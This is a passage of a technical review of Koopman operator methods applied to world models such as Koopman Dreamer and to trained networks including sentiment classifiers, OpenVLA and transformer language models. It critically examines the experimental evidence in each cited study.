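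At step 64, Koopman Dreamer has a lower reward error than DreamerV3 on eight of the nine tasks, but its mean error across tasks is 6 percent higher. Its error on the remaining task must therefore exceed DreamerV3's by more than 0.6, about half of the average error. Koopman Dreamer thus improves long-horizon reward prediction on most tasks, but not reliably. Errors at step 64 may matter little for these agents, because their policies train on 15-step rollouts.

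In a second experiment, a simulated drone used laser distance measurements to reach a target in a 50-metre area with 120 cylindrical obstacles. Over 240 flights per method, Koopman Dreamer reached the target in 73.8 percent and DreamerV3 in 53.8 percent. This 20-point difference is more than four times its standard error, so chance variation between flights is very unlikely to explain it. But each method used a single trained model for all its flights, so the experiment does not show how much success rates vary between training runs. DreamerV3 had a slightly higher mean return, 169 against 162.

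Li and colleagues then removed parts of the model and tested each version on 80 flights in a single scene.

| Version | Success | Mean return | Typical change between actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 71.2% | 163.8 | 0.97 |
| No limit on the radii | 72.5% | 130.3 | 4.00 |
| No teacher | 68.8% | 143.2 | 1.06 |
| No bilinear term | 8.8% | 15.6 | 0.52 |

Removing the limit on the radii lowered the mean return but not the success rate, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the return overlap (141 to 185 for the full model and 108 to 152 without the limit). The clearest effect was less smooth control, with the squared change between consecutive actions quadrupling. Predictions also got worse, as the observation error at step 64 rose from 0.0160 to 0.0228, above DreamerV3's 0.0181.

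The version without the limit predicted observations worse than DreamerV3 but reached the target in 72.5 percent of flights, compared with DreamerV3's 53.8 percent. The comparison is rough because DreamerV3's figure comes from three scenes instead of one, but it suggests that most of the improvement over DreamerV3 comes from something other than the bounded spectrum. The bilinear term is one candidate, since the success rate falls almost to zero without it. The multi-step losses are another, and training DreamerV3 with them would test this.

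### Choosing the radius

Li and colleagues trained six versions of the drone model, all with a lower limit of 0.75 on the radii and with upper limits from 0.90 to 1.20. The largest learned radius ranged from 0.849 to 1.026 across the versions. The table shows four of them and the share of a signal that A alone would retain at each one's largest learned radius.

| Largest radius | Signal left after 15 steps | Signal left after 64 steps | Memory error at step 64 | Lowest error of the six versions in |
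|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.849 | 9% | 0.003% | 0.0140 | memory |
| 0.881 | 15% | 0.03% | 0.0233 | full observation, laser distances, velocity |
| 0.943 | 41% | 2.3% | 0.0518 | position relative to the target, reward |
| 1.026 | 147% | 517% | 2.2675 | none |

The smallest radius gives the lowest memory error but not the best predictions of anything outside the model. Strong contraction pulls different latent states together, so the distance between them is small whether or not they still contain useful information. As the radius increases from 0.943 to 1.026, the memory error rises 44-fold and the observation predictions get worse.

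The error bound correctly predicts this order. If we ignore L and assume equal new errors at every step, the accumulated error after 64 steps is 6.6δ, 8.4δ, 17δ and 160δ for the four radii. The squared errors should then rise by factors of 1.6, 6.7 and 590 relative to the smallest radius. The measured factors are 1.7, 3.7 and 162, so the error grows with the radius, but less than this simplified bound predicts at the two largest radii.

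These radii are a poor guide to the environment's time scales. In all six versions, the largest radius ended between 61 and 66 percent of the way from the lower limit to the upper one. In the main drone model, the radii started at 0.87, which is 60 percent of the way, and the largest ended at 0.881. The chosen interval and starting value therefore seem to have mostly determined the largest radius.

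### Where longer memory could be stored

At a radius of 0.881, A halves a signal every 5.5 steps, or roughly every half second of flight. To fly successfully, the model needs a much longer memory than that if it has to remember an obstacle it can no longer detect. The average Koopman Dreamer flight lasted 195 steps.

During a flight, much of the necessary information does not have to be remembered at all. Every observation includes the drone's velocity, its position relative to the target and the laser distances, so the encoder can restore what A has lost. In a rollout without observations, the stochastic state can do something similar. Suppose one memory entry follows

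```
h → 0.881 h + 0.119 z        where z = +1 if h is positive and −1 if it is negative
```

If h starts at 1, z is 1 and the next h is 0.881 + 0.119 = 1, so h stays at 1. It also stays at −1 if it starts there. The entry stores one bit permanently, although its eigenvalue in A is 0.881. The bilinear term could also slow the decay under particular actions, because a constant action adds a fixed matrix to A.

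An analyst could find out which route a trained model uses by replacing z with its average value during a rollout and checking which predictions get worse after 20 or 30 steps. The drone's position relative to the target would be a good quantity to track. The recorded actions largely determine how far the drone moves, but the model still has to remember where the drone started. This may be why predictions of relative position were best with a radius of 0.943, while faster decay was enough for velocity.

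### A diagonal model with fixed decay rates

Controlling the eigenvalues also helps with training, as in the 2023 model of Mondal and colleagues, which uses a diagonal matrix K. When the model is trained on a long rollout, gradients pass backwards through every step. The gradient from a prediction k steps ahead changes by a factor of exp(kμΔt) along each mode, where μ is the real part of the mode's continuous-time eigenvalue and Δt is the time step. The mode itself grows or shrinks by the same factor over k steps forwards, so limiting the eigenvalues prevents both gradients and predictions from exploding.

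Mondal and colleagues found that an ordinary feedforward network became unstable when trained on rollouts longer than 10 steps, while the Koopman model could train on much longer ones. They tested both models on recorded data from three simulated walking robots. On the expert recordings of a one-legged hopper, the squared error over 100 steps was 0.007 for the Koopman model and 0.500 for the feedforward network.

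A gated recurrent unit, the kind of network that updates DreamerV3's memory, reached 0.006. It had a lower state error than the Koopman model on seven of nine datasets, usually by a small margin. The linear Koopman model's main advantage was speed, since it can compute all the steps of a rollout in parallel. It trained about twice as fast on 100-step sequences. These results support the claim that a simple linear transition can match a nonlinear one, but not the claim that it predicts better.

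Mondal and colleagues also compared giving every mode the same fixed decay rate, μ = −0.2, with letting training adjust each rate between −0.3 and −0.1. Both versions started with increasing frequencies. The fixed rates gave slightly lower errors on the walker (0.090 against 0.102) and the cheetah (0.300 against 0.320). With fixed rates, training can still change all the decay factors together through the learned time step Δt, but it can't make one mode decay more slowly than another. Accurate 100-step predictions therefore don't require a spectrum that separates fast processes from slow ones, and the equal decay rates don't show which processes last longer.

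Mondal and colleagues also put the model into TD-MPC, an agent that chooses actions by simulating several plans and comparing their predicted returns. The Koopman version outperformed the original agent on average over four tasks. It trained with 20-step predictions, while the original used five-step predictions because it became unstable at 20. Mondal and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. They suspect that the changing data distribution during reinforcement learning hurts their model, and they did not test random environments.

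### Correcting a rollout by re-encoding it

In *Course Correcting Koopman Representations* (2023), Fathi, Gehring and colleagues found that rollouts made by repeatedly multiplying by K drift away from the true trajectory over long horizons. Earlier models had kept such rollouts stable by restricting the eigenvalues and training on long sequences. The drift comes partly from the decoder, which can map different latent states to the same environment state even when the states that follow them are different. The predicted path can therefore cross itself and continue in a new direction, which is impossible for a deterministic system whose next state depends only on its current one.

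The proposed remedy is to decode the latent state every k steps and encode the result again. This needs no new observation, and it removes any part of the latent state that does not correspond to a decodable state. Doing it at every step works less well because the encoder and decoder add small errors each time. The reported results use the best of four intervals, from 10 to 100 steps.

Over 1,000 steps, re-encoding reduced the squared error of a model with a linear decoder by a factor of 51 for a pendulum and 19 for the Duffing oscillator. The exception was the continuous-time version of the two-variable map from the earlier examples. That system has an exact three-dimensional lifting, so there is no drift to correct, and re-encoding with a linear decoder raised the error over 100 steps by about 40 percent.

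Fathi and colleagues also tested whether better predictions lead to better control. They trained a model to predict a robot's motion and to copy an expert's actions, then gave it the true state only once every 100 steps. On a scale where the expert scores 100, re-encoding raised the hopper's score from 18 to 54, the cheetah's from 15 to 64 and the walker's from 18 to 62. An agent that saw the true state at every step scored between 83 and 99.

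The most accurate long predictions in these experiments came from rollouts with re-encoding, which makes them nonlinear, so the spectrum of K does not fully describe them. Replacing K with a nonlinear network while keeping the re-encoding further reduced the 1,000-step error for the pendulum, the Duffing oscillator and the chaotic Lorenz system.

### Why accurate dynamics can still produce bad plans

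A planner uses a world model to estimate the cost of many possible action sequences and carries out the one with the lowest estimate. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, show exactly how prediction errors limit this procedure. Let D(u) be the true cost of a plan u and D̂(u) the cost that the model predicts. Let g be the largest difference between the two over all the plans the planner considers. If û is the chosen plan and u* the truly best one, then

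```
D(û)  ≤  D̂(û) + g  ≤  D̂(u*) + g  ≤  D(u*) + 2g
```

The outer steps use the definition of g, and the middle step holds because the planner chose û for its low predicted cost. The chosen plan is therefore at most 2g worse than the best one.

Even when the average error is low, g can be large. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, and the model predicts the cost of 999 of them perfectly. Their true costs all lie between 1 and 2. The last plan leads to a crash with a true cost of 10, but the training data include no similar situation, and the model predicts a cost of 0. The average error is 0.01, yet the planner will choose the plan that crashes. If the model instead predicted a cost of 20 for that plan, the error would do no harm. You et al. call a plan with a misleadingly low predicted cost a hole. Holes are most likely where the planner's actions lead to states outside the training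 data.

The spectrum enters the analysis through the "spectral tax". An encoder with a limited number of outputs should choose observables whose next values are predictable and which form a nearly closed set, so that a linear step gives an accurate prediction. The spectral tax is the predictability that the encoder has to give up to keep the closure error below a chosen limit. If the Koopman operator is self-adjoint, meaning that its spectrum is real and its eigenfunctions are orthogonal, the most predictable observables are eigenfunctions. These form a closed set, so the tax is zero, but non-normality raises it.

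This tax concerns only states similar to the training data, and You and colleagues state that it does not determine control performance on its own. A well-behaved latent matrix can still help a planner, because their bound multiplies every one-step error by the sum of the norms ‖Aⁱ‖ over the planning horizon. For a five-step plan and a spectral radius of 0.9, this sum is 4.1 for a normal matrix and 83 for the non-normal matrix with 0.9 twice on its diagonal and 10 above it. But a small sum helps little if the error in unfamiliar states is large.

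One test of the argument used a planner on two simulated tasks, moving between two rooms and pushing an object into place. Each task was run with two training losses and three random seeds per loss, for 12 runs in total. Prediction error on held-out data had a rank correlation of only 0.024 with the success rate. A score based on how accurate the predictions were in the states the planner reached had a correlation of 0.62. In the pushing task, three models with nearly equal prediction errors succeeded in 78, 84 and 92 percent of trials.

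The inequality is proven, but the experimental evidence is weak. With 12 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.1 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.62, and about −0.6 to 0.6 for the correlation of 0.024. If each success rate comes from 50 trials, as the even-numbered percentages suggest, the best and worst scores of three equally good models would differ by 14 points or more about one time in eight. You et al. ask for a replication with five seeds, and report that selecting models by the new score did not work better than selecting them by success.

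They also claim that the correlation between average error and success tends to zero once plans leave the training data. Their proof shows only that a low average error guarantees nothing in states outside that data. Average error and success could still be correlated in practice, for example if better training improves predictions both inside and outside the data.

### Testing a model on the quantities that matter

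Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, proposes measuring the relevant errors more directly. Starting from a recorded state, the model predicts the latent state five steps later from the recorded actions. The encoder also produces a latent state from the state the environment actually reached. The test compares the two latent states on a chosen set of quantities, F, which contains the predicted reward, the predicted value and the 16 directions in which the encoded states vary most. Dividing each quantity's error by its normal spread makes the errors comparable.

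Vakalis applied the test to five released versions of TD-MPC2, the successor to TD-MPC, on a task in which a simulated cheetah has to run.

| Parameters | Return | Error on F | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.3 | 0.91 | 0.042 |
| 5 million | 26.1 | 0.30 | 0.028 |
| 19 million | 91.5 | 0.28 | 0.053 |
| 48 million | 43.9 | 0.36 | 0.031 |
| 317 million | 0.9 | 2.62 | 0.091 |

The error on F has a rank correlation of −0.90 with the return, compared with −0.30 for the reward error. The largest model fails completely, and its error on F is far higher than those of the other models.

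Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, because a random ordering would produce a rank correlation at least this strong, in either direction, 8 percent of the time. The test also compares only models that perform badly, given that the maximum return is 1,000. Vakalis notes that the largest model plans well on related tasks, with returns of about 800 to 930 on two of them, and has low errors on F there. This is better evidence than the correlation on the cheetah alone. She also reports that dividing the reward and value errors by their normal spread recovers the order of the returns, so part of the advantage comes from the scaling.

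The test uses the model's own nonlinear predictions, without fitting a Koopman matrix or measuring eigenvalues. Like Koopman analysis, it measures how accurately a model advances chosen observables. An analyst could apply it to versions of Koopman Dreamer with different radii to see whether changing the spectrum improves predictions of the quantities a planner needs.

### When a stable rollout drifts towards familiar states

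A contracting model can also be stable while its prediction error grows. Suppose the true state stays at 5 forever, but the model has mostly seen states near 0 and has learned x → 0.8x. Its eigenvalue of 0.8 is stable, and rollouts from different starting points quickly converge. But starting from 5, the model predicts 0.54 after ten steps, and its error grows at every step, approaching 5.

The earlier error bound covers this case. From the true state, the model predicts 4 instead of 5, so the one-step error δ is 1. With κ = 0.8, the bound on the accumulated error is δ/(1 − κ) = 5, which matches the actual error. Contraction keeps the accumulated error finite, but it is small only if the one-step error is small.

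In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found signs of this behaviour in recurrent state-space models, the design used in Dreamer. They trained models on four control tasks with five seeds each and ran 50-step rollouts. They executed the same actions in the simulator and compared the robot's predicted and actual body positions. To measure uncertainty, they trained five separate networks to predict the next latent state and recorded how much their predictions differed.

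When rollouts started in unfamiliar states, the disagreement between the networks was high at first but soon fell to the level seen in rollouts from familiar states, while the error in body position did not fall. In rollouts from familiar states, the disagreement stayed low while the error grew. Plots of the latent states suggest why. Rollouts from unfamiliar states moved towards familiar regions, where the networks' predictions agree even though the real robot is in a different state.

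Berger and colleagues describe this attraction as a qualitative observation because it is based on two-dimensional plots of selected rollouts. They also chose the states with the highest disagreement as their unfamiliar starting states, which may exaggerate the drop in disagreement, since extreme values tend to be followed by less extreme ones. This objection does not apply to the rollouts from familiar states, where the error also grew without a rise in disagreement.

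The models also predicted more reward than the simulator gave for the same actions. Berger and colleagues suggest that familiar regions often coincide with good behaviour, because a trained agent behaves well much of the time. The policy may also contribute, because it learned to choose actions with high predicted returns and so would favour actions whose rewards the model overestimates, as a planner would.

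A Koopman matrix fitted to such rollouts could have all its eigenvalues inside the unit circle and small residuals on held-out rollouts. It would describe the model correctly, but the model would return to familiar states even when the environment does not. Koopman Dreamer may have this problem too, because bounding the radii limits how strongly A can amplify an error but does not determine where the other terms move the memory. Replaying the imagined actions in the environment, as Berger and colleagues did, would show whether its rollouts have the same bias.

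## What has been found by fitting Koopman matrices to trained networks?

Most published Koopman fits are to trained networks that classify text or signals or predict the next word. They show what a fitted surrogate can reveal about a network but are only indirect evidence about world models. In most cases, researchers matched modes to labels such as "positive word" or "chemistry question" but did not test the effect of changing a mode inside the network.

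### A film-review classifier

An early example is KANN (Koopman Analysis of Neural Networks), which Naiman and Azencot (2023) presented in *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks*. They posted a first version of the paper in 2021 and believed it was the first to use a Koopman method to understand trained networks.

Naiman and Azencot trained a gated recurrent unit with 256 memory entries to judge whether a film review was positive or negative, and it reached 87 percent accuracy on test reviews. The network reads one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They ran it on 64 test reviews, each padded with zeros to 1,000 tokens, and stored the hidden state after every token. They then compressed the states with a singular value decomposition and fitted a matrix C that maps each compressed state to the next. This is plain DMD on a reduced state, without the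 words as inputs.

Four eigenvalues of C had an absolute value above 0.99:

| Eigenvalue | Half-life in tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.9999 | about 6,900 |
| 0.9965 | 198 |
| 0.9942 ± 0.0035i (two eigenvalues) | 119 |

The complex pair takes almost 1,800 tokens to complete one cycle and has almost vanished by then, so in practice it decays rather than oscillates. Naiman and Azencot define a mode's memory horizon as the number of steps it takes to shrink to a chosen fraction of its initial size. With that fraction set to 1 percent, all four modes have horizons of roughly 800 tokens or more, longer than 98 percent of the reviews.

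Leaving the words out of the fit could distort these values. Suppose a memory entry loses 1 percent of its value per token, while a positive review adds a steady 0.01 per token and a negative review subtracts the same amount. The entry settles at 1 or −1. A fit that ignores the words then gives an eigenvalue of 1, which suggests permanent memory, although the entry would halve in 69 tokens if the words stopped. The padding may have a similar effect. Almost every recording contains at least 200 steps of padding, and if the network processed those steps, its state had time to settle. The fit would then include many pairs of nearly identical consecutive states, which would pull the eigenvalues towards 1.

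To interpret an eigenvector, Naiman and Azencot measured how strongly each hidden state projects onto it and shaded the words of a review accordingly. In their examples, the projection onto the first two eigenvectors jumps at "amazing" and "special", while the projection onto the complex pair jumps at "mess", "waste" and "muddled". To check this over the whole test set, they labelled words as positive or negative with a simple word-count classifier and counted how many coincided with a projection of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found that 62 percent of the positive words and 74 percent of the negative words did.

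These percentages are hard to interpret because there is no figure for neutral words. A slow mode keeps its value for many tokens, so a high projection stays high for the neutral words that follow. If 60 percent of neutral words also passed the threshold, the match with positive words would mean very little.

In the readout test, Naiman and Azencot kept only the part of the hidden state that lies along two of the eigenvectors at a time. They passed it to the network's final layer, which turns a hidden state into a score. The first two eigenvectors gave a score below 0.5 for all 64 reviews, and the complex pair gave a score above 0.5 for all 64. They conclude that the four eigenvectors track positive and negative words.

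One would expect this result from a network that keeps two running totals and compares them. However, each score fell on the same side of 0.5 whether the review was positive or negative, so the test does not show that either total depends on the review. A mode close to the average hidden state would also produce the same verdict every time. Checking whether the size of each component predicts the network's verdict would be more informative. The test intervenes only on the last layer, since the network never processed more of the review from an edited state.

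Naiman and Azencot also refitted C with a Fourier basis instead of the singular value decomposition. The relative squared error of the predicted states rose from 0.035 to 0.973, which is barely better than predicting zero every time. The dominant eigenvalues moved by only 0.02 on average, which they take as a sign of robustness. Two fits can therefore agree on eigenvalues near one even when one of them captures almost none of the dynamics.

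### A heartbeat network and the prediction tests

The second network compresses a recorded heartbeat of 140 time steps into 64 numbers and reconstructs it. It learned only from normal beats, so a large reconstruction error marks a beat as abnormal. Its test accuracy was 98.6 percent.

Naiman and Azencot took the final encoded states of 64 normal beats, kept only the part belonging to one complex pair of eigenvectors, and ran the network's decoder on the result. Each of four pairs reproduced a different feature of a normal beat, such as the minimum near step 3 or the maximum at step 103. Naiman and Azencot had chosen these features by hand as the places where normal and abnormal beats differ. For each feature, the best of the four Koopman pairs matched the signal more closely than the best of four principal components.

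Naiman and Azencot's formula for this test has a problem. It takes the absolute value of each entry in the matrix that projects onto a pair. For a complex-conjugate pair, the entries are already real, so this step only makes the negative ones positive, and the result is generally no longer the intended projection. For example, the matrix that projects onto (1, −1) has entries 0.5 and −0.5. Making them all positive gives the projection onto (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the intended direction. If the code follows the printed formula, the decoded signals show what the decoder does with altered states, but not what each Koopman pair contributes.

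They also infer that the network represents all beats as normal, because the states of normal and abnormal beats separated less well after projection onto the five dominant Koopman eigenvectors than before. But the projection may simply have removed the information that distinguishes the two kinds of beat.

To test C itself, they replaced each hidden state with C's prediction from the previous state. The network's classification stayed the same for more than 99 percent of reviews and more than 97 percent of heartbeats, with relative squared errors of 0.095 and 0.0056, respectively. This tests only one-step prediction, and they did not compare it with simply copying the previous state. Copying might do almost as well, since one token rarely changes the classification of a whole review.

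A more demanding test, reported in an appendix, used a recurrent network that had to remember three digits over 30 blank steps and then output them. Naiman and Azencot gave C the first three hidden states, computed while the network read the digits, and generated all later states by applying C repeatedly. From these states, the network's output layer still gave the correct answer more than 80 percent of the time. This is much better evidence that a linear surrogate can follow a trained network, although this network suits the method unusually well. Its recurrent weight matrix is orthogonal by design, so apart from the effect of the nonlinearity, the network already rotates its memory without shrinking it. Naiman and Azencot's description also suggests that they fitted and tested C on the same 32 sequences.

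### Comparison with fixed-point analysis

The main alternative to KANN is fixed-point analysis. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied it to four kinds of recurrent network on three sets of reviews. Their method first searches for hidden states h that hardly change when the input is zero, by minimising

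```
q = (1/N) ‖ h − F(h, 0) ‖²
```

They found about 500 such states in each network and differentiated the update F at each one. The derivative with respect to the hidden state is a matrix that describes how a disturbance develops, and the derivative with respect to the input is a matrix that describes how a word changes the state.

The fixed points lay along a curve. Positive words pushed the state towards one end and negative words pushed it towards the other. Between such words, it stayed roughly where it was. This is called a line attractor, and a network can use it to keep a running score. At each fixed point, the eigenvector with an eigenvalue close to one pointed along the curve. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), which also uses fixed-point analysis, describes the general pattern for N categories as a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a line when there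 are two categories.

Naiman and Azencot argue that their method is global, because it does not depend on a set of fixed points, and that it shows the attractor has more than one dimension. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had also found several slow modes, although Naiman and Azencot contrast their own four eigenvalues with the single dominant component in that earlier work. Maheswaranathan and colleagues wrote that several modes probably contribute, but chose to study only the slowest. A mode's time constant is the number of steps it takes to shrink to 37 percent of its size. In their main example, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100. The second to fourth KANN eigenvalues correspond to time constants of 285 and 172 tokens. The two methods agree fairly well, given that the networks and reviews were different.

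KANN is global in that it fits one matrix to all the recorded states, but that matrix may not be accurate everywhere, because it is an average over the recording and its dictionary contains only the compressed state coordinates. Fixed-point analysis gives a separate matrix for each region and explicitly sets the input to zero, whereas KANN leaves the input out of the fit. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also compared neutral words with positive and negative ones, and found that the neutral words moved the state much less.

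A single Koopman matrix for all states can only approximate modes that exist near particular states, which matters for phrases such as "not bad". Naiman and Azencot found an eigenvector whose projection highlights such phrases, but they support this mainly with examples. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) gives a more specific account using the fixed-point approach. In an artificial task, "extremely" strengthened the sentiment of only the next word, while "not" reversed the sentiment of the next four. The trained network had a single mode with an eigenvalue near one for the running score. Near the states it reached after "not" or "extremely", it also had faster-decaying modes that matched how long each word's effect lasted.

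Fixed-point analysis worked poorly on the digit-copying task. With blank input, the matrix at the fixed point was almost the identity, and its forecasts were nearly always wrong until the network supplied the last few true states. However, Naiman and Azencot used one fixed point for the whole sequence, so they did not test a version that switches between many local matrices.

### Regime labels in a joint-embedding model

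JEPA models, which predict in an abstract representation space, are closer to world models. Ruiz-Morales and colleagues trained a linear predictor M together with the encoder, rather than fitting it to a finished network. They also prove a result about which Koopman eigenfunctions such a model can learn.

Let f(x) be the encoding of a window x of a time series and x′ the window some steps later. The proof uses a simplified loss in which the same encoder processes both windows. In practice, a slowly updated copy of the encoder processes x′. With 𝒦 for the Koopman operator, the expected loss splits into two parts:

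```
loss  =  E‖ M f(x) − (𝒦f)(x) ‖²  +  E‖ (𝒦f)(x) − f(x′) ‖²
```

The first part of the loss measures M's error in predicting the average next encoding. The second measures how far the actual next encoding scatters around that average. The regime labels are the eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1 described earlier. If f outputs these labels, the second part is zero, and the first is also zero if M leaves the labels unchanged, so regime labels minimise the loss.

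An encoder that outputs the same vector for every window also has zero loss, as in the collapse discussed earlier. An encoder that outputs the phase of a noiseless sine wave as a point on a circle does too, because M can be a rotation. Fixing M at the identity would generally rule out the rotating phase but not the constant vector. The proof shows that regime labels are one way to minimise the loss, but it doesn't explain why training would produce them.

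In the synthetic test by Ruiz-Morales and colleagues, the clusters do not seem to depend on the near-identity predictor, because a control run with a randomly initialised M also produced visible clusters. This contradicts their claim that the near-identity predictor is the key bias that forces the encoder to learn the labels. The near-identity predictor does make the learned matrix easier to read.

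The clusters may also form because the two windows share two-thirds of their content, which rewards encodings that hardly change. Ruiz-Morales and colleagues report that windows without overlap also gave satisfactory results, so the overlap is less likely to be the whole explanation.

They tested the modes by comparing clusters with the known signal types and by checking that M hardly moved the cluster centres. The average shift was 0.8 percent, but this adds little evidence because M was within about 2 percent of the identity. They did not test whether changing a label inside the encoding changed the predictions accordingly.

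### Looking for a world model inside a robot policy

A network trained only to choose actions might still learn to predict their consequences. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) looked for this ability in OpenVLA, a robot policy with seven billion parameters. OpenVLA takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot arm movements. It learned by imitating recorded demonstrations and has no component for predicting future states.

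The dataset covers 400 episodes of simulated manipulation tasks, 66,931 steps in all. For each step, it contains the network's activations at four layers and the embedding of the camera image, which is the network's initial encoding of the scene. Small models called probes were then trained to predict, from the activations at time t, how the embedding would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. Predicting the change is harder than predicting the next embedding, since consecutive embeddings are very similar.

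The best probes explained 9 to 18 percent of the variance in the change after one step, depending on the set of tasks, and 52 to 67 percent after 30 steps. Molinari and colleagues attribute the lower one-step figures to noise, which dominates the small changes between neighbouring frames. Linear probes did at least as well as small neural networks. Probes with access to the activations did better than probes that used only the image embeddings, for every set of tasks and every time interval.

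Molinari and colleagues use Koopman theory only to motivate their probing experiments, which do not estimate a Koopman matrix or any eigenvalues. They treat the robot and its environment under a fixed policy as one system, use the activations at one layer as a dictionary, and prove that extended DMD recovers the future of any fixed observable as the amount of data and the number of dictionary functions go to infinity. This result would apply to any sufficiently rich dictionary, including one unrelated to OpenVLA. The OpenVLA layer has 4,096 activations, so the theorem does not guarantee that predictions from them will be accurate.

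The results show that the activations contain information about what will happen next, but this may not amount to a world model. The activations also encode the policy's next movement, which largely determines how the image will change and which the image embedding alone does not contain. Giving the baseline probe the chosen action as well would help distinguish information about the environment from information about the policy's plan.

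The comparison also favours the activations because the best probe used both activations and embeddings in 12 of the 16 combinations of task set and time interval. In those cases, it had all the information available to the baseline and more. However, an early checkpoint of OpenVLA showed no consistent advantage over the embeddings, so the advantage seems to depend on training and not just on the larger number of inputs.

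Molinari and colleagues did not intervene on the network. They averaged the activations over all image patches to save computation, and they note that this prevents them from editing a predicted change. One could test this by altering the activations so that the probe predicts a different outcome, then checking whether the policy outputs a different movement.

### Treating layers as time

Researchers can also fit a Koopman matrix to a language model by treating the layer number as time. A transformer, the standard design for these models, passes text through a fixed series of layers, each of which modifies the hidden state. The matrix maps the state at one layer to the state at the next.

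An eigenvalue means something different when the matrix is fitted across a transformer's layers instead of the time steps of a world model's rollout. In a rollout, the same transition applies at every step, so Kᵗ gives a forecast for any t. In a transformer, each layer has its own weights, and the sequence stops after the last one. Suppose the first layer doubles a number and the second halves it, so that 1 becomes 2 and then 1 again. The least-squares factor for both steps is (1·2 + 2·1)/(1² + 2²) = 0.8, although neither layer multiplies by 0.8. Applying this factor twice gives 0.64, so the eigenvalue would suggest decay even though the number returns to 1.

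There is also less to forecast across layers. A half-life of 69 layers has little meaning in a network with 36 layers, and it does not measure how long the model retains information about an earlier word. The hidden state of a single token also does not determine that token's state at the next layer, because each layer mixes in information from other tokens.

In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) fitted Koopman matrices to seven language models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For each subject, they fitted one matrix of rank 100 to all the steps between layers.

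Kayal and Dashti's main example is a model with 3 billion parameters and 36 layers. The fit explained none of the squared size of the next state for the first step, 35 and 48 percent for the next two steps, about 99 percent in the interior, and 73 percent for the last step. All seven models had the same general profile. They conclude that the interior of a transformer is nearly linear.

Much of the 99 percent may arise because each layer changes the state only slightly. Kayal and Dashti compared the fit with copying the previous state unchanged, using five subjects. Copying gave an average relative error of 0.245 and the matrix gave 0.190, a reduction of 22 percent. The matrix therefore captures something beyond the similarity between successive states, but far less than one might expect from the 99 percent figure. They do not report the copying error separately for the interior layers, where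 it would be most informative.

They also tried a nonlinear dictionary based on a Gaussian kernel. Its errors ranged from 0.64 to 11.83, which they take as support for a linear description. But always predicting zero would give an error of 1, so several of these fits were bad. The comparison shows that this kernel was a poor choice, but it doesn't show that nonlinear terms are unnecessary.

### Topic fingerprints

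For each subject, Kayal and Dashti ranked the modes by how much they contribute to the hidden states and took the space spanned by the top 50 as a "spectral fingerprint". They compared subjects by the angles between these spaces. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a subject's closest neighbour belonged to the same broad category, such as the humanities, 72 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent by chance. When they split each subject's questions in half and computed a fingerprint from each half, the two fingerprints matched for 97 percent of subjects.

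Less obviously, econometrics, computer security and college computer science all had machine learning among their closest neighbours. Kayal and Dashti suggest that the model applies the same kind of quantitative reasoning to these subjects. Shared vocabulary or similar question formats could also explain the result.

The fingerprints clearly contain information about the subject, but it is doubtful that they need the Koopman part of the analysis. The comparison between subjects does not use the eigenvalues at all, except in so far as they help to define the modes. Kayal and Dashti also varied the number of modes:

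| Modes in the fingerprint | Neighbour in the same category | At least one of the three nearest neighbours matches by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |
| 50 | 72% | 75% |
| 100 | 72% | 74% |

For the last column, they compared the three nearest fingerprints with the three subjects whose names are closest in meaning. With 100 modes, the fingerprint contains every mode of the rank-100 matrix, so the ranking of the modes makes no difference. The division into separate modes makes no difference either, because any set of directions spanning the same space would give the same fingerprint. Yet the results are nearly the same as with 50 modes.

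Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not test static representations, which ignore the order of the states. Examples are the average hidden state for a subject and the directions in which its hidden states vary most. This comparison is especially important because the states change little from layer to layer, so the directions of greatest variation may span almost the same space as the modes. If static representations sort the subjects as well as the fingerprint does, the fingerprint shows where the model's states lie but gives little information about how the layers transform them.

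Kayal and Dashti also state that they did not intervene on the modes, so their evidence is a correlation between fingerprints and subject labels. Researchers could remove one subject's modes from the hidden states and test whether the model's performance drops more on that subject than on others. Removing the same number of principal directions would be a useful control.

### How little of this concerns world models directly

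None of these studies fitted a Koopman matrix to the latent states of a trained Dreamer-type model or a video world model. The most similar network they examined is Naiman and Azencot's review classifier, which updates its memory with a gated recurrent unit, as DreamerV3 does. But the classifier receives a new word at every step, while a world model in a rollout generates its own next inputs and receives only actions from outside.

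That difference should make the analysis easier in one respect, because an analyst can record or choose every action in a rollout and include it in the fit. This removes the ambiguity that the missing words create in KANN. The difference also makes accurate one-step predictions less reassuring, because the model's errors feed into its later predictions.

Other work covers parts of the problem. Redman fitted matrices to the behaviour of trained agents, but in real environments rather than in a learned model. Comas Massague and colleagues edited eigenvalues in a video-prediction model, but the matrix was part of that model from the start. Berger and colleagues ran trained recurrent state-space models and found that their rollouts drift towards familiar states. They did not fit a matrix, which might show the drift as a mode. A direct experiment would be to fit a matrix to such rollouts, test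 it over many steps on new rollouts, and then change the latent state along a single mode to see whether the world model itself responds as the eigenvalue predicts.

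## Does the decomposition explain how the original network works?

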